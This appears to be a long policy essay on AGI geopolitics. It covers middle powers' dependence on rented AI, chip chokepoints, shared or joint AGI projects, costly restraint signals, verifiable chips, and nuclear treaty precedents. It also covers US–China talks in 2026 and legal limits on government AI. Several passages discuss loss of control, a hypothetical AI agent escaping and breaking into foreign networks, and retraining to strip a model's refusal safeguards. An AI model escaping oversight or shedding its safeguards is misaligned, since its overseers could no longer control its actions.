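A national model would let a government keep its secrets within the country and serve languages that foreign companies neglect, and no foreign company could switch it off. But the United States and China have more than 90 per cent of the world's computing power, according to Draudt-Véjares and Lee (2026), and Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no single middle power can match either country. RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that AI will frustrate countries that hope to become more independent, and says the gap between middle and great powers may grow.

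The frontier premium also complicates the case for a national model. If the premium is small, a government can adapt an open-weight model for much less money. If it is large, the national model will be too weak to replace the foreign one. The country would probably still train its model on chips that the United States can restrict. Depending on those chips is less risky than renting a foreign model, because chips already in a data centre keep working after an embargo begins, whereas the provider of a rented model can cut off access the same day. A modest national programme may be worth having mainly for its staff, who would know how to test foreign models and keep a substitute running.

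Several middle powers could pool their money and engineers. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests that India, France and Japan could work together, and offers two European precedents, the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. Neither is a close match. European governments launched Airbus in 1970, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. Airbus had time to catch up because an aircraft design can sell for decades, but an AI model can be out of date within a year. CERN's members lose little by sharing their discoveries, because no country becomes safer by learning about a new particle first. Partners building AGI would each worry about where the computers were and who could lock the others out.

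Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed by Reed, sees promise in a pooled project but thinks it probably won't happen. As a fallback, he suggests that countries ask what will stay scarce once intelligence is abundant. Even then, he expects the United States to have more leverage than they do and a reason to build replacements at home.

### What ASML can and cannot do for the Dutch

The best-known chokepoint outside the superpowers is the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the most advanced chips. Suppose the United States cut the Netherlands off from AGI and the Dutch government responded by threatening to stop exporting these machines.

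The Dutch would lose their AI on the first day of a cutoff, while their embargo on EUV machines would hurt chipmakers only gradually. If chipmakers had 250 machines and normally added 50 a year, a one-year embargo would leave them with 250 instead of 300, a sixth less capacity than planned. Dutch engineers could also stop servicing the installed machines, which would hurt sooner. But many of those machines are in Taiwan and South Korea, so this would hurt countries in much the same position as the Netherlands.

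The United States could also retaliate at the same point in the supply chain. ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a San Diego company it bought in 2013, and American export law covers products that depend on American parts. So far only Washington has used this chokepoint. In 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government did not renew the licence ASML needed to ship an EUV machine to China.

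In *Challenges to Chokepoints*, Dylan studied the negotiations over such controls and interviewed former senior officials from both countries. He chose ASML because it was the chokepoint most likely to give a middle power leverage, and concluded that it gives little on its own. If he is right, a smaller supplier is unlikely to provide more. But those negotiations were about selling machines to China, and a Dutch government facing the loss of access to AGI might accept a much more damaging dispute.

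The Netherlands would get more leverage from ASML if it joined a coalition. Together, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply machines, optics, materials and chips that the United States could not replace for years. But all five rely on the United States for their defence, and each would be tempted to make a separate deal. If each independently had an 80 per cent chance of refusing one, the chance that all five would refuse would be about 33 per cent.

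Taiwan is the clearest example of the problem. It can hardly threaten to withhold chips from the United States, which it counts on to deter a Chinese invasion. Its chip industry protects it instead because other countries would suffer economically if China took the island. That kind of protection may be the most any middle power can expect from a chokepoint, and it is close to the aim of the Carnegie proposal.

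Using a chokepoint also weakens it, because it gives the country that is cut off a reason to build its own supply. ORF Middle East, a research institute, takes China's progress towards its own EUV prototype as a sign that export controls can speed up self-reliance. If the American government lost access to Dutch machines, it would have the same reason to build its own, and AGI might help it do so faster.

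### Aligning with a supplier

A government could instead try to become a customer that suppliers don't want to lose. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends strategies for "sovereign AI", which it defines as the ability to influence, develop and use AI in line with national interests. One approach it considers is alignment with a superpower, which it says brings the most advanced technology quickly and without the cost of inventing it, but leaves a junior partner with few options if the superpower's priorities change. Those priorities did change four months after the paper came out in February. South Korea hopes to avoid this weakness. Draudt-Véjares and Lee write that it treats alignment with the United States as a way to build industrial and geopolitical leverage of its own, but they leave open whether it can maintain that balance.

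Forethought suggests that middle powers could secure access by hosting data centres for the leading companies, using a lot of AI, and buying shares in the companies that make it. None of these would have made much difference in June. The order applied to people according to their nationality, wherever the computers were, and Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud business to revoke access for "all users in all regions". A host country could perhaps seize the machines, but it would also need the model's parameters and people who could run the model. Shareholders cannot waive an export control, although their dividends would give the country some of the income from AI.

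Heavy use makes a country and its AI supplier depend on each other, though not necessarily equally. Suppose a country provides 3 per cent of a supplier's revenue and runs 40 per cent of its government casework on the supplier's AI. A cut-off would give the supplier a bad quarter but cause a national emergency in the country. If thirty such countries bought together, they would provide 90 per cent of the supplier's revenue, and it would lobby hard on their behalf.

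Other governments deal with both superpowers. In June, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on AI supply chains. Three weeks later it became a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organisation. It has a data-centre deal worth up to $10 billion that involves Nvidia, and its officials say it received a record $2.8 billion of Chinese investment in 2025. But the US State Department says that countries cannot be trusted partners in Pax Silica while taking a substantive part in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. If Washington enforces that, fewer countries will be able to work with both superpowers.

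### Using foreign AI and preparing to lose it

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, sees an advantage for middle powers in staying out of the AI race. They have working bureaucracies and industries that AI could improve, and they can avoid spending money on a race they would not win. Ding's history of industrial revolutions supports this advice, since the countries that used a technology most widely often did better than those that invented it. But those countries owned their machines, while a government that rents its AI depends on the supplier. If it adopts AI faster than its neighbours, it can gain more from the technology, but it will also lose more if the supplier cuts off access.

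Suppose a tax office uses AI to handle 100,000 cases a day and loses access to it for nineteen days. If the office has dismissed the staff who once did the work, it will have a backlog of 1.9 million cases. If it keeps an open-weight model ready that can handle four-fifths of the cases, the backlog will be 380,000.

A government can treat a substitute as insurance against a cut-off. If the substitute would reduce the country's loss from $5 billion to $1 billion and costs $200 million a year to maintain, it is worth having whenever the chance of a cut-off is above 5 per cent a year. After June 2026, few governments could be confident that the chance is lower than that. If the frontier premium grows, a weaker model would save less of the $5 billion, so the chance of a cut-off would have to be higher to justify paying for one.

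The Austrian institute oiip is less worried about dependence than most. It says open models keep catching up with the frontier, at least for now. It thinks states other than the United States and China can therefore get AI that is good enough for their strategic needs without building frontier models, and that their real choice is between forms of controlled dependence. Having a credible substitute also helps in negotiations, because a supplier has less to threaten with.

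The substitute depends on Chinese companies continuing to publish their models. Most of China's leading AI companies release their best models openly, but it is hard to make money that way. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. They might stop publishing to earn more, or Beijing might decide to keep a model as good at hacking as Mythos inside China. China would then be a chokepoint too, because governments that relied on its models could keep the copies they had but would fall further behind every month.

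### Poor countries

Poor countries have fewer of these options. Countries other than the United States and China have almost four-fifths of the world's people but a tenth or less of its computing power, and much of that is in rich countries. The World Bank counts nearly 600 million people in Africa without electricity, so many governments there cannot easily run a large data centre, even if someone gives them the chips.

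Frontier AI is also much more expensive relative to a poor government's budget. Take a country of 20 million people with an average income of $600 a year, whose government collects 15 per cent of national income, or $1.8 billion. The million AI workers from the earlier example, at $40 a day each, would cost more than the whole economy produces. Ten thousand would cost $146 million a year, about 8 per cent of the budget. With the cheapest version of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI priced at $6 per million tokens of output, they would cost about $22 million, or 1.2 per cent. A poor government could afford a good deal of cheap AI but very little of the best, so a large premium for frontier models would hurt it more than it would hurt France.

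Cheap AI could still do more for such a country than for a rich one. In a district with one doctor and no tax lawyer, even a fairly good AI may be far better than what people have now. The obstacles are then practical, such as missing records, unreliable connections and no one to act on the AI's advice.

Poor countries also have little to bargain with. Some have minerals that the industry needs, and the Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt. But the buyers are few and powerful, and a government that lives on mineral exports can rarely go without the income for long. Many developing countries have hoped to grow by selling cheap labour abroad, through clothing factories or call centres. AGI would compete directly with call centres, and robots might later compete with the factories. Amandeep Gill, the United Nations' technology envoy, has warned of a "Second Great Divergence",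 a repeat of the gap that opened between countries in the industrial revolution. Countries that fell behind then could later catch up partly because their wages were low, and that advantage would be worth much less if machines did the work.

Even a poor country's ruler might be able to rent enough AI to watch the opposition. He would then depend on the foreign supplier to stay in power, and an order like the one of 12 June would end his police's AI surveillance overnight. The supplier's government could use this dependence to demand that he treat his people better, or it could demand a mine or a military base and let the police carry on as before.

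## Ways of handling the gap between states

A government that rents its AI mostly has to adapt to the gap between states. Governments that lead in AI have more choice, and people have proposed five approaches for them.

| Approach | What happens to the gap | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lead and deny rivals | It stays open or widens | Nobody, though rivals have to put up with it |
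| Share access or income | It stays open, but others get some of the benefit | Other states trust the leader to keep sharing |
| Build AGI jointly | It closes among members and stays open for everyone else | Members trust one another, and outsiders trust the project |
| Keep the lead but bind oneself | It stays open, but the leader gives up some ways of using it | Rivals trust that the limits will hold |
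| Agree to slow or stop | It stops growing | Each side trusts that the other is not building in secret |

A government can combine these approaches, for instance by denying chips to a rival while sharing AI with its allies.

### Keeping the lead and denying rivals

One approach is to stop any rival from getting AGI first, or soon enough afterwards to matter. A government can restrict sales of chips and chipmaking tools, guard its laboratories against theft and help its companies build faster. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI.

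The Trump administration also wants to stay ahead. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

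Denial requires neither a treaty nor trust, so a government can begin at once. But it depends on the rival being unable to replace what it loses. Bessent said China was ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chips it could still buy, because it was trying to build its own supply, and that it was probably many years behind. If China is closer than he thinks, the controls will soon stop working. Denial would also have to come early, because in the RAND simulations it rarely stopped a bloc whose AI research was already accelerating itself.

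The rival must also tolerate falling behind. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days of the new restrictions. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire the same month. A rival that feared for its survival might do much worse than withhold metals. Even if denial works, the leader has to decide what to do with its lead.

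### Sharing access or income

A leading state can keep its lead in AI but let other countries use its AI, or give them part of the money it earns, so that they have less reason to steal the technology, race to catch up or attack. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) recommends giving major benefits to countries outside a leading project for this reason, and Aschenbrenner's proposed deal with China includes a share of the peaceful benefits.

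Money would matter most to poor countries. Suppose AGI adds $5 trillion a year to the leader's income, and the leader pays a tenth of that to the other 7.9 billion people, about $63 each. The poor country in the earlier example, with 20 million people and a budget of $1.8 billion, would receive almost $1.3 billion, or 70 per cent of its budget. For France, $63 is about half a day's output per person. China's share would not make it any safer from an American superintelligence.

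Access to the AI itself would do more for a rival's security, provided that the leader could not withdraw it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that would make this possible. A foreign government could run the leader's model on its own chips, in private and for as long as it liked, but could not copy the model off the chips or remove its safeguards. The leader could charge a market price for access. But a leader that shares this year's model need not share next year's. Chips could block a new model from running until its developer had shared it, but Aarne and Petrie think this would be hard to do without a trusted third party to hold the model.

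The approach therefore relies on the leading state's continued goodwill. In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, poor households wanted the vote because they could not count on handouts continuing. Between states, the equivalent of the vote is a share in the control of AGI.

### Building AGI jointly

In a joint project, several governments would own the leading AI and decide together how to use it. Forethought supports this because it thinks whoever builds AGI first might end up governing the world without planning to.

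The argument begins with a decision every developer must make about what the AGI will aim at and whose orders it will follow. The obvious choice is to have it obey the project's governing board, which would then have the last word wherever the AGI's written rules were unclear or needed changing. If an intelligence explosion followed, the board would soon control superintelligence. Unless other states quickly restrained it, the project could automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system. Whether to hand power back, for example by publishing the model, would be the project's own decision.

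Forethought calls this speculative. It depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how far the project can manage without outside suppliers. Forethought does not plan to continue the line of research that included this essay, and says it holds the essay's recommendations weakly. They cover only what becomes more desirable if this scenario is a serious possibility, and leave other considerations aside.

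A company is less likely than any other possible builder of AGI to become a world government, because its home government has far more force and can take it over. Forethought still prefers that governments build AGI. Corporate boards were not designed to hold political power, and an AGI that obeyed a chief executive could make that person a dictator. If a company did build AGI, its government would probably intervene anyway, in a hurry and without foreign partners.

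The case for sharing control among several governments is that the others can resist if one turns authoritarian. If five governments have equal votes, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of turning authoritarian over some period, the chance that three or more do so is less than 1 per cent. The real benefit would be smaller, because authoritarian movements often grow in several countries at once. It would disappear if one member had a majority of the votes, or if one member had all the computers on its territory and was willing to lock the others out.

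Forethought would limit membership to democracies, for three reasons:

- The United States would probably refuse to share power with the whole world and might then build AGI alone.
- The largest gain in representation comes early. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it only by about ten.
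- In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people approved of government by the military or a strong leader. In the countries most likely to join, the figure was 31 per cent.

The second reason is the weakest. It may be right about how much variety of opinion a project would include, but billions of people would still be excluded, and it would not matter to them that the exclusion was small on a logarithmic scale. The survey measures what citizens say they like, which may not predict how their governments would behave inside a joint project.

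Votes in the project would be weighted and fixed. If each country had one vote, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. Giving each person one vote would let a member take over by creating digital citizens or using robots to raise very large numbers of children. Forethought admits that fixed votes could become very unfair if populations changed a lot.

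The arrangement would be temporary, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years, when people have thought more and AGI can help them. Forethought's model is Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Its members began under interim agreements in 1964, when the American partner had about 61 per cent of the votes, and agreed final terms in 1971 that capped each member at 40 per cent. But the other members had bargaining power because they ran the ground stations and telephone networks at the other end of every call. Partners in an AGI project might have no comparable bargaining power by the time they renegotiated.

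A coalition would also be harder to stop than one country. It would have more military power, could include the whole chip supply chain, and would face fewer potential enemies. Forethought recognises this. Its preferred project is therefore also the one most likely to become a world government. To China, a club of democracies with that much power might look worse than a purely American project, so Forethought wants credible assurances that the coalition would respect outsiders' sovereignty. The essay does not explain how to make those assurances credible.

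### Keeping the lead but binding oneself

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines whether the United States, if it were close to being able to dominate the world, could convince other countries that it wouldn't. The paper defines "trampling" as using an AI advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as deciding not to, even when it would be easy. Patell and Guest do not claim that restraint is the best policy, but they argue in its favor that a rival that expects to be trampled may start a war first, which would be terrible for the United States even if it won.

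A penalty that looks large today may look small to a country that AGI has made far richer and stronger (the power shift problem). A government that means well now may also change its mind or lose an election before its country gains the advantage (the type shift problem).

One way to make a promise believable is to attach a cost to it. Patell and Guest sort these costly signals by when the promiser bears the cost and whether the cost depends on keeping the promise.

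| Signal | When the government pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation if broken |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money if it keeps the promise | Assets held by a third party |

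Sunk and instalment costs cannot show a rival that the American government is restrained in this case. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a preventive war would cost the United States 500, and that dominating the world would be worth 1,000 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would accept costs of up to 500 to reassure its rival and avoid the war. The aggressive one would accept up to 1,500, because it also wants the chance to dominate. Since the aggressive government would accept any cost that the restrained one would, the rival cannot tell which it faces by the costs it accepts.

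A penalty for breaking the promise works only if it is large enough. The aggressive government gains 1,000 by breaking its word, so with a penalty of 300 it still comes out 700 ahead. It keeps its word if the penalty is more than 1,000, although the rival still doesn't know which kind of government it is dealing with. Damage to a government's reputation is unlikely to be a penalty that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and other states can do little to punish a country that has grown much more powerful than they are.

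Reducible costs avoid these weaknesses. The United States could place many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If it trampled another country, the host could seize or destroy them. Because the United States could keep using the chips, nobody would need to agree on a date for returning them. But a government strong enough to trample a rival might also be able to take the chips by force, though it would have to strike the rival and the host at the same moment. The deposit could also shrink relative to the American economy. A trillion dollars is about 3 per cent of that economy today, and would be 0.3 per cent if it grew tenfold.

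The alternative to a penalty is to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The country's AI would either lack the necessary abilities, such as designing superweapons, or refuse to use them no matter who asked. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably. An AI that helps with ordinary research might also produce something that a government could use for conquest without further help from AI. And each system would have to refuse to help build a successor without the same limits, which would make mistakes in those limits dangerously hard to correct.

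#### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest suggest combining several weaker measures, hoping they reassure more together than any one does alone. One is to write respect for other states' sovereignty into the model specification, the document that sets out how a developer's AI should behave. The text could draw on promises the United States has already made, such as those in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China. If an officer asked the AI to plan an attack that would disable another country's nuclear command, it should refuse.

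The government could retrain the model, so the specification would need safeguards. Officials could promise to follow a public procedure when changing the specification, to audit any removal of the sovereignty rule, and to give as few people as possible access to versions of the model without that rule. A president could still get round these safeguards, but more people would find out and could object. The sovereignty rule would also need careful wording. The Trump administration partly justified its 2025 air strikes on Iran's nuclear programme as the defence of another nation, and a government could use similar reasoning to violate a rival's sovereignty.

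Other measures concern the decision to use force. The president could appoint people with a record of caution, or declare that the United States will not strike first with weapons derived from AI. Congress could require officials to tell it about secret weapons programmes that they can now disclose to only a few of its members. It could also demand a say before any first strike. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-run weapons might involve no soldiers and end within hours, so a new law would need different criteria. Patell and Guest warn that some of these changes could backfire by suggesting that the United States has new AI weapons to regulate.

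One idea is to build weapons that could fire only after an attack, or that would disable themselves on crossing a border. These would reassure a rival only if they made up much of the American arsenal and nobody, including the Americans, could fool their sensors. Another idea is a mechanism that would automatically lock important military computers if the United States struck first, though a false alarm could leave an innocent country defenceless. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran is a partial precedent, because UN sanctions returned automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

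These measures look inadequate if a rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it, but Patell and Guest think that real governments are much less sure. A rival might see a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then trample others. The combined risk is 12 per cent. If a preventive war would do the rival a tenth as much harm as being trampled, the rival would attack when the risk was above 10 per cent. Modest measures that cut the chance of being trampled from 40 to 30 per cent would lower the combined risk to 9 per cent and prevent the war.

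Promises by companies would not be enough. Patell and Guest cite evidence that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state power.

### Agreeing to slow or stop

States could agree to slow AI development, which would keep the gap from growing while people learned to control the technology, or to stop it, which would keep anyone from building superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to put more effort into safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking a race. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has gone further and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

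Whether two governments would keep such an agreement depends on what each thinks it would gain by racing alone. In this invented example, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint because the winner might lose control of its AI.

| One government's choice | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 8 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 3 |

If the other government slows down, slowing is worth 8 to a government and racing is worth 6. If the other races, slowing is worth 0 and racing is worth 3. Slowing is then the better choice when a government is more than 60 per cent confident that the other will slow too, so inspections that raise confidence from 50 to 70 per cent could make an agreement work. But a government that thinks it can win safely might value racing alone at 10 instead of 6. It would then do better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, and inspections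 could help only if cheating were punished. Agreement therefore depends first on both governments fearing that they will lose control.

A limit on computing power also loosens as researchers find more efficient methods. If efficiency doubles every year, the same limit allows eight times as much effective training after three years. Aarne and Petrie add that a country with more chips could use them to search for better methods and gain an advantage without exceeding the limit. Limits on what AI can do would avoid this, but they would require tests that no developer could cheat.

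### Chips that can prove how they are used

The chips that Aarne and Petrie describe would make several of the five approaches easier to check. Each AI chip would have a small "guarantee processor" beside it, sealed in a case that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had done, such as how large a training run was, without revealing the model or the data. It could also block anything that broke agreed rules. If changing the rules required cryptographic signatures from all or most members, no member could change them alone. A state that made its own chips could leave the arrangement by producing ordinary ones, but others would have time to notice.

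Aarne and Petrie list seven ways to stop one state from getting too far ahead:

1. limits on what goes into AI, such as computing power or data
2. limits on the total computing power in data centres
3. limits on what AI can do
4. shared access to the leading models
5. a mutual veto
6. a single international project
7. limits on the size of armed forces

They think supply-chain tracking could enforce the limit on total computing power without special chips. With a veto, each bloc could switch off much of the other's AI, for example by refusing to renew its chips' licences. They expect blocs to use the threat mainly to negotiate, and compare it to a less explosive version of mutual assured AI malfunction.

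The leader would rather promise only to respect others' sovereignty, for instance by not building defences that could defeat their nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. A follower negotiating such a promise can name the weapons that threaten it today, but the leader may invent new ones later, when the follower is too weak to demand anything. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect followers to insist on a balance of power while they still have leverage, and leaders to resist promising more than respect for sovereignty.

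Both sides would also need to trust the chips. Cryptographers have long suspected that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened a published encryption standard, and China would worry about similar tricks in an American design. Each side could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors could also take random samples from the factories. If they examined one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 altered devices, and a 99 per cent chance if there were 5,000. Large-scale secret training would need many altered chips, so sampling is fairly good at catching it. But stealing a model might need only one, which the inspectors would almost certainly miss. Patell and Guest also cite an estimate that the technology might take several years to develop.

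### What a rival could verify

Some of the claims that the five approaches depend on are much easier to check than others.

| Claim by the leading state | How well a rival could check it |
|---|---|
| It has shared its income or its current model | Easily, because the rival has received them |
| It has placed chips under another country's control | Well, with inspectors on the site |
| It has a certain number of large data centres | Partly, from satellite pictures, electricity use and chip sales |
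| A known data centre has kept to a limit on training | Only with intrusive inspection or chips of the new kind |
| A known model refuses to help attack other states | Poorly, because anyone with the model's parameters can cheaply retrain it |
| It has no secret advanced models | Only by tracking most of the country's computing power |
| It will not want to dominate others later | Not at all |

Patell and Guest point out that to verify a guarantee about the behaviour of American AI, a rival would have to check the known models and confirm that there were no secret ones. The United States would not want to reveal how its models work, since that could help the rival build its own. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements, but each side would have to trust the AI that did the monitoring.

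### The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Governments have tried versions of these approaches with nuclear weapons. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for joint control. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mines onwards, and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to protect itself from punishment. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs, destroy the few it had and hand over its knowledge.

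The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic bombs and destroy existing ones. It also refused to give up its veto. Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further because it could not work without the Soviet Union.

The plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet government had only an American promise to destroy those bombs in the last stage, with no penalty for breaking it. Even after destroying its bombs, the United States would have known how to make more. Stalin also had an alternative, since his scientists were already working on a bomb, which they tested in 1949. A joint AGI project that invited China in late, or promised to share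 control after the dangerous period, would face the same objections. China might accept if it believed that it could not catch up, but by then the leading state might see little reason to make the offer.

The less demanding Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let the five states that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Other members promised not to acquire any and accepted inspections of their nuclear materials. In return they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty combines denial with sharing and a weak form of self-restraint.

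The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has held better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Both superpowers wanted the treaty and pressed their allies to join, and many of those allies had a nuclear power's protection. Bombs also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and which inspectors can measure.

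AGI would lack some of these advantages. States could share reactors while holding back bombs because a reactor cannot destroy a city. The separation was imperfect, since India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The same AGI that designs medicines could design weapons, and only its safeguards would prevent the second use. Copying a model is also far easier than enriching uranium. But training one takes large data centres and advanced chips, which are hard to acquire, as enrichment plants are, so a similar treaty would probably have to focus on those.

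The treaty also shows that temporary privileges can become indefinite. It was to last 25 years, after which its members would decide on its future. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, and the five still have their weapons. In 1994, Ukraine had agreed to join and give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States had promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Any country asked to trust a stronger state's promise of restraint will remember this.

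### Where diplomacy stood in late 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House expected the two sides to meet for the dialogue by November. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), so the name does not mean that the talks are only about AI far beyond human ability.

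On 10 November Bessent said the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

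The understanding has very little detail so far. VOA notes that it appears in no written statement from the talks, and *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that neither side has explained how it will work. An outsider would struggle to check compliance, since an officer who approves an AI's plan in five seconds still technically counts as human involvement. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both wanted at least minimal safeguards but "didn't get into definitions", according to Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* (translated).

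The incident channel may be more useful, because it does not depend on trust. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into Chinese networks, both governments would want Beijing to know it was an accident. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for similar reasons, though they remained enemies.

None of this limits the race. The new chip restrictions came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The understanding also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. Trump told Xi that their countries would never have a problem while both men were in charge, according to NDTV, but Trump has only two years left in office. The two expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

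The United Nations has wider membership but less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both deal with civilian AI, and neither can give orders to a state. The Security Council can, but the United States and China each have a veto. At a summit in Shenzhen, Trump, Xi and Russia's Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that covers UN reform among other subjects, but Trump also said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A UN agency with real authority over AI therefore seems unlikely while he is president.

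## Ways of limiting a government that has AGI at home

Citizens who want to limit their own government usually have nothing comparable to the armies that states keep in case other states break their promises. They rely on laws that the government can change and on courts that need the government to carry out their rulings.

Any government can ignore the constitution meant to limit it. Limits have often held anyway because people refused to carry out unlawful orders, as German civil servants did in 1920, but AGI could do those people's jobs. A safeguard against a government with AGI must therefore be enforceable by someone other than the ruler, and it must still work when the ministries have no officials left who might refuse orders. No existing proposal fully meets both conditions, though some come closer.

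### What the law already covers

A legislature can forbid an agency to do something, such as track people without a warrant, and let people sue if the agency harms them. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions such as looking for a kidnapped child, preventing an imminent terrorist attack or finding a suspect in a serious crime. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. The act sets looser rules for searching recorded footage and exempts military, defence and national security uses. A government that called a protest movement a security threat could claim the exemption, though a court might reject the claim.

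In the United States, the executive branch writes many of the rules for the government's own AI. In April 2025 the White House budget office ordered agencies to test "high-impact" AI before using it, to monitor it, and to give people it affects a way to appeal to a human. The order does not cover national security systems, agencies can waive parts of it, and a later president can withdraw it without Congress's approval. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own directive on autonomous weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not rule out weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves.

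The Constitution is much harder to change, but the government can sometimes avoid its limits. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to get records of a person's past movements from a phone company. Agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate never voted on it. The government could use AGI to analyse all of that data without any change in the law.

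### The Pentagon and Anthropic

This gap in the law was part of the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The dispute began over whether a supplier may hold a government to stricter limits than the law does. The Pentagon had used a version of Claude for national security work since March 2025. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. With those terms in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a top secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

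That autumn the Pentagon wanted Claude on a new internal platform and told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave it three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs.

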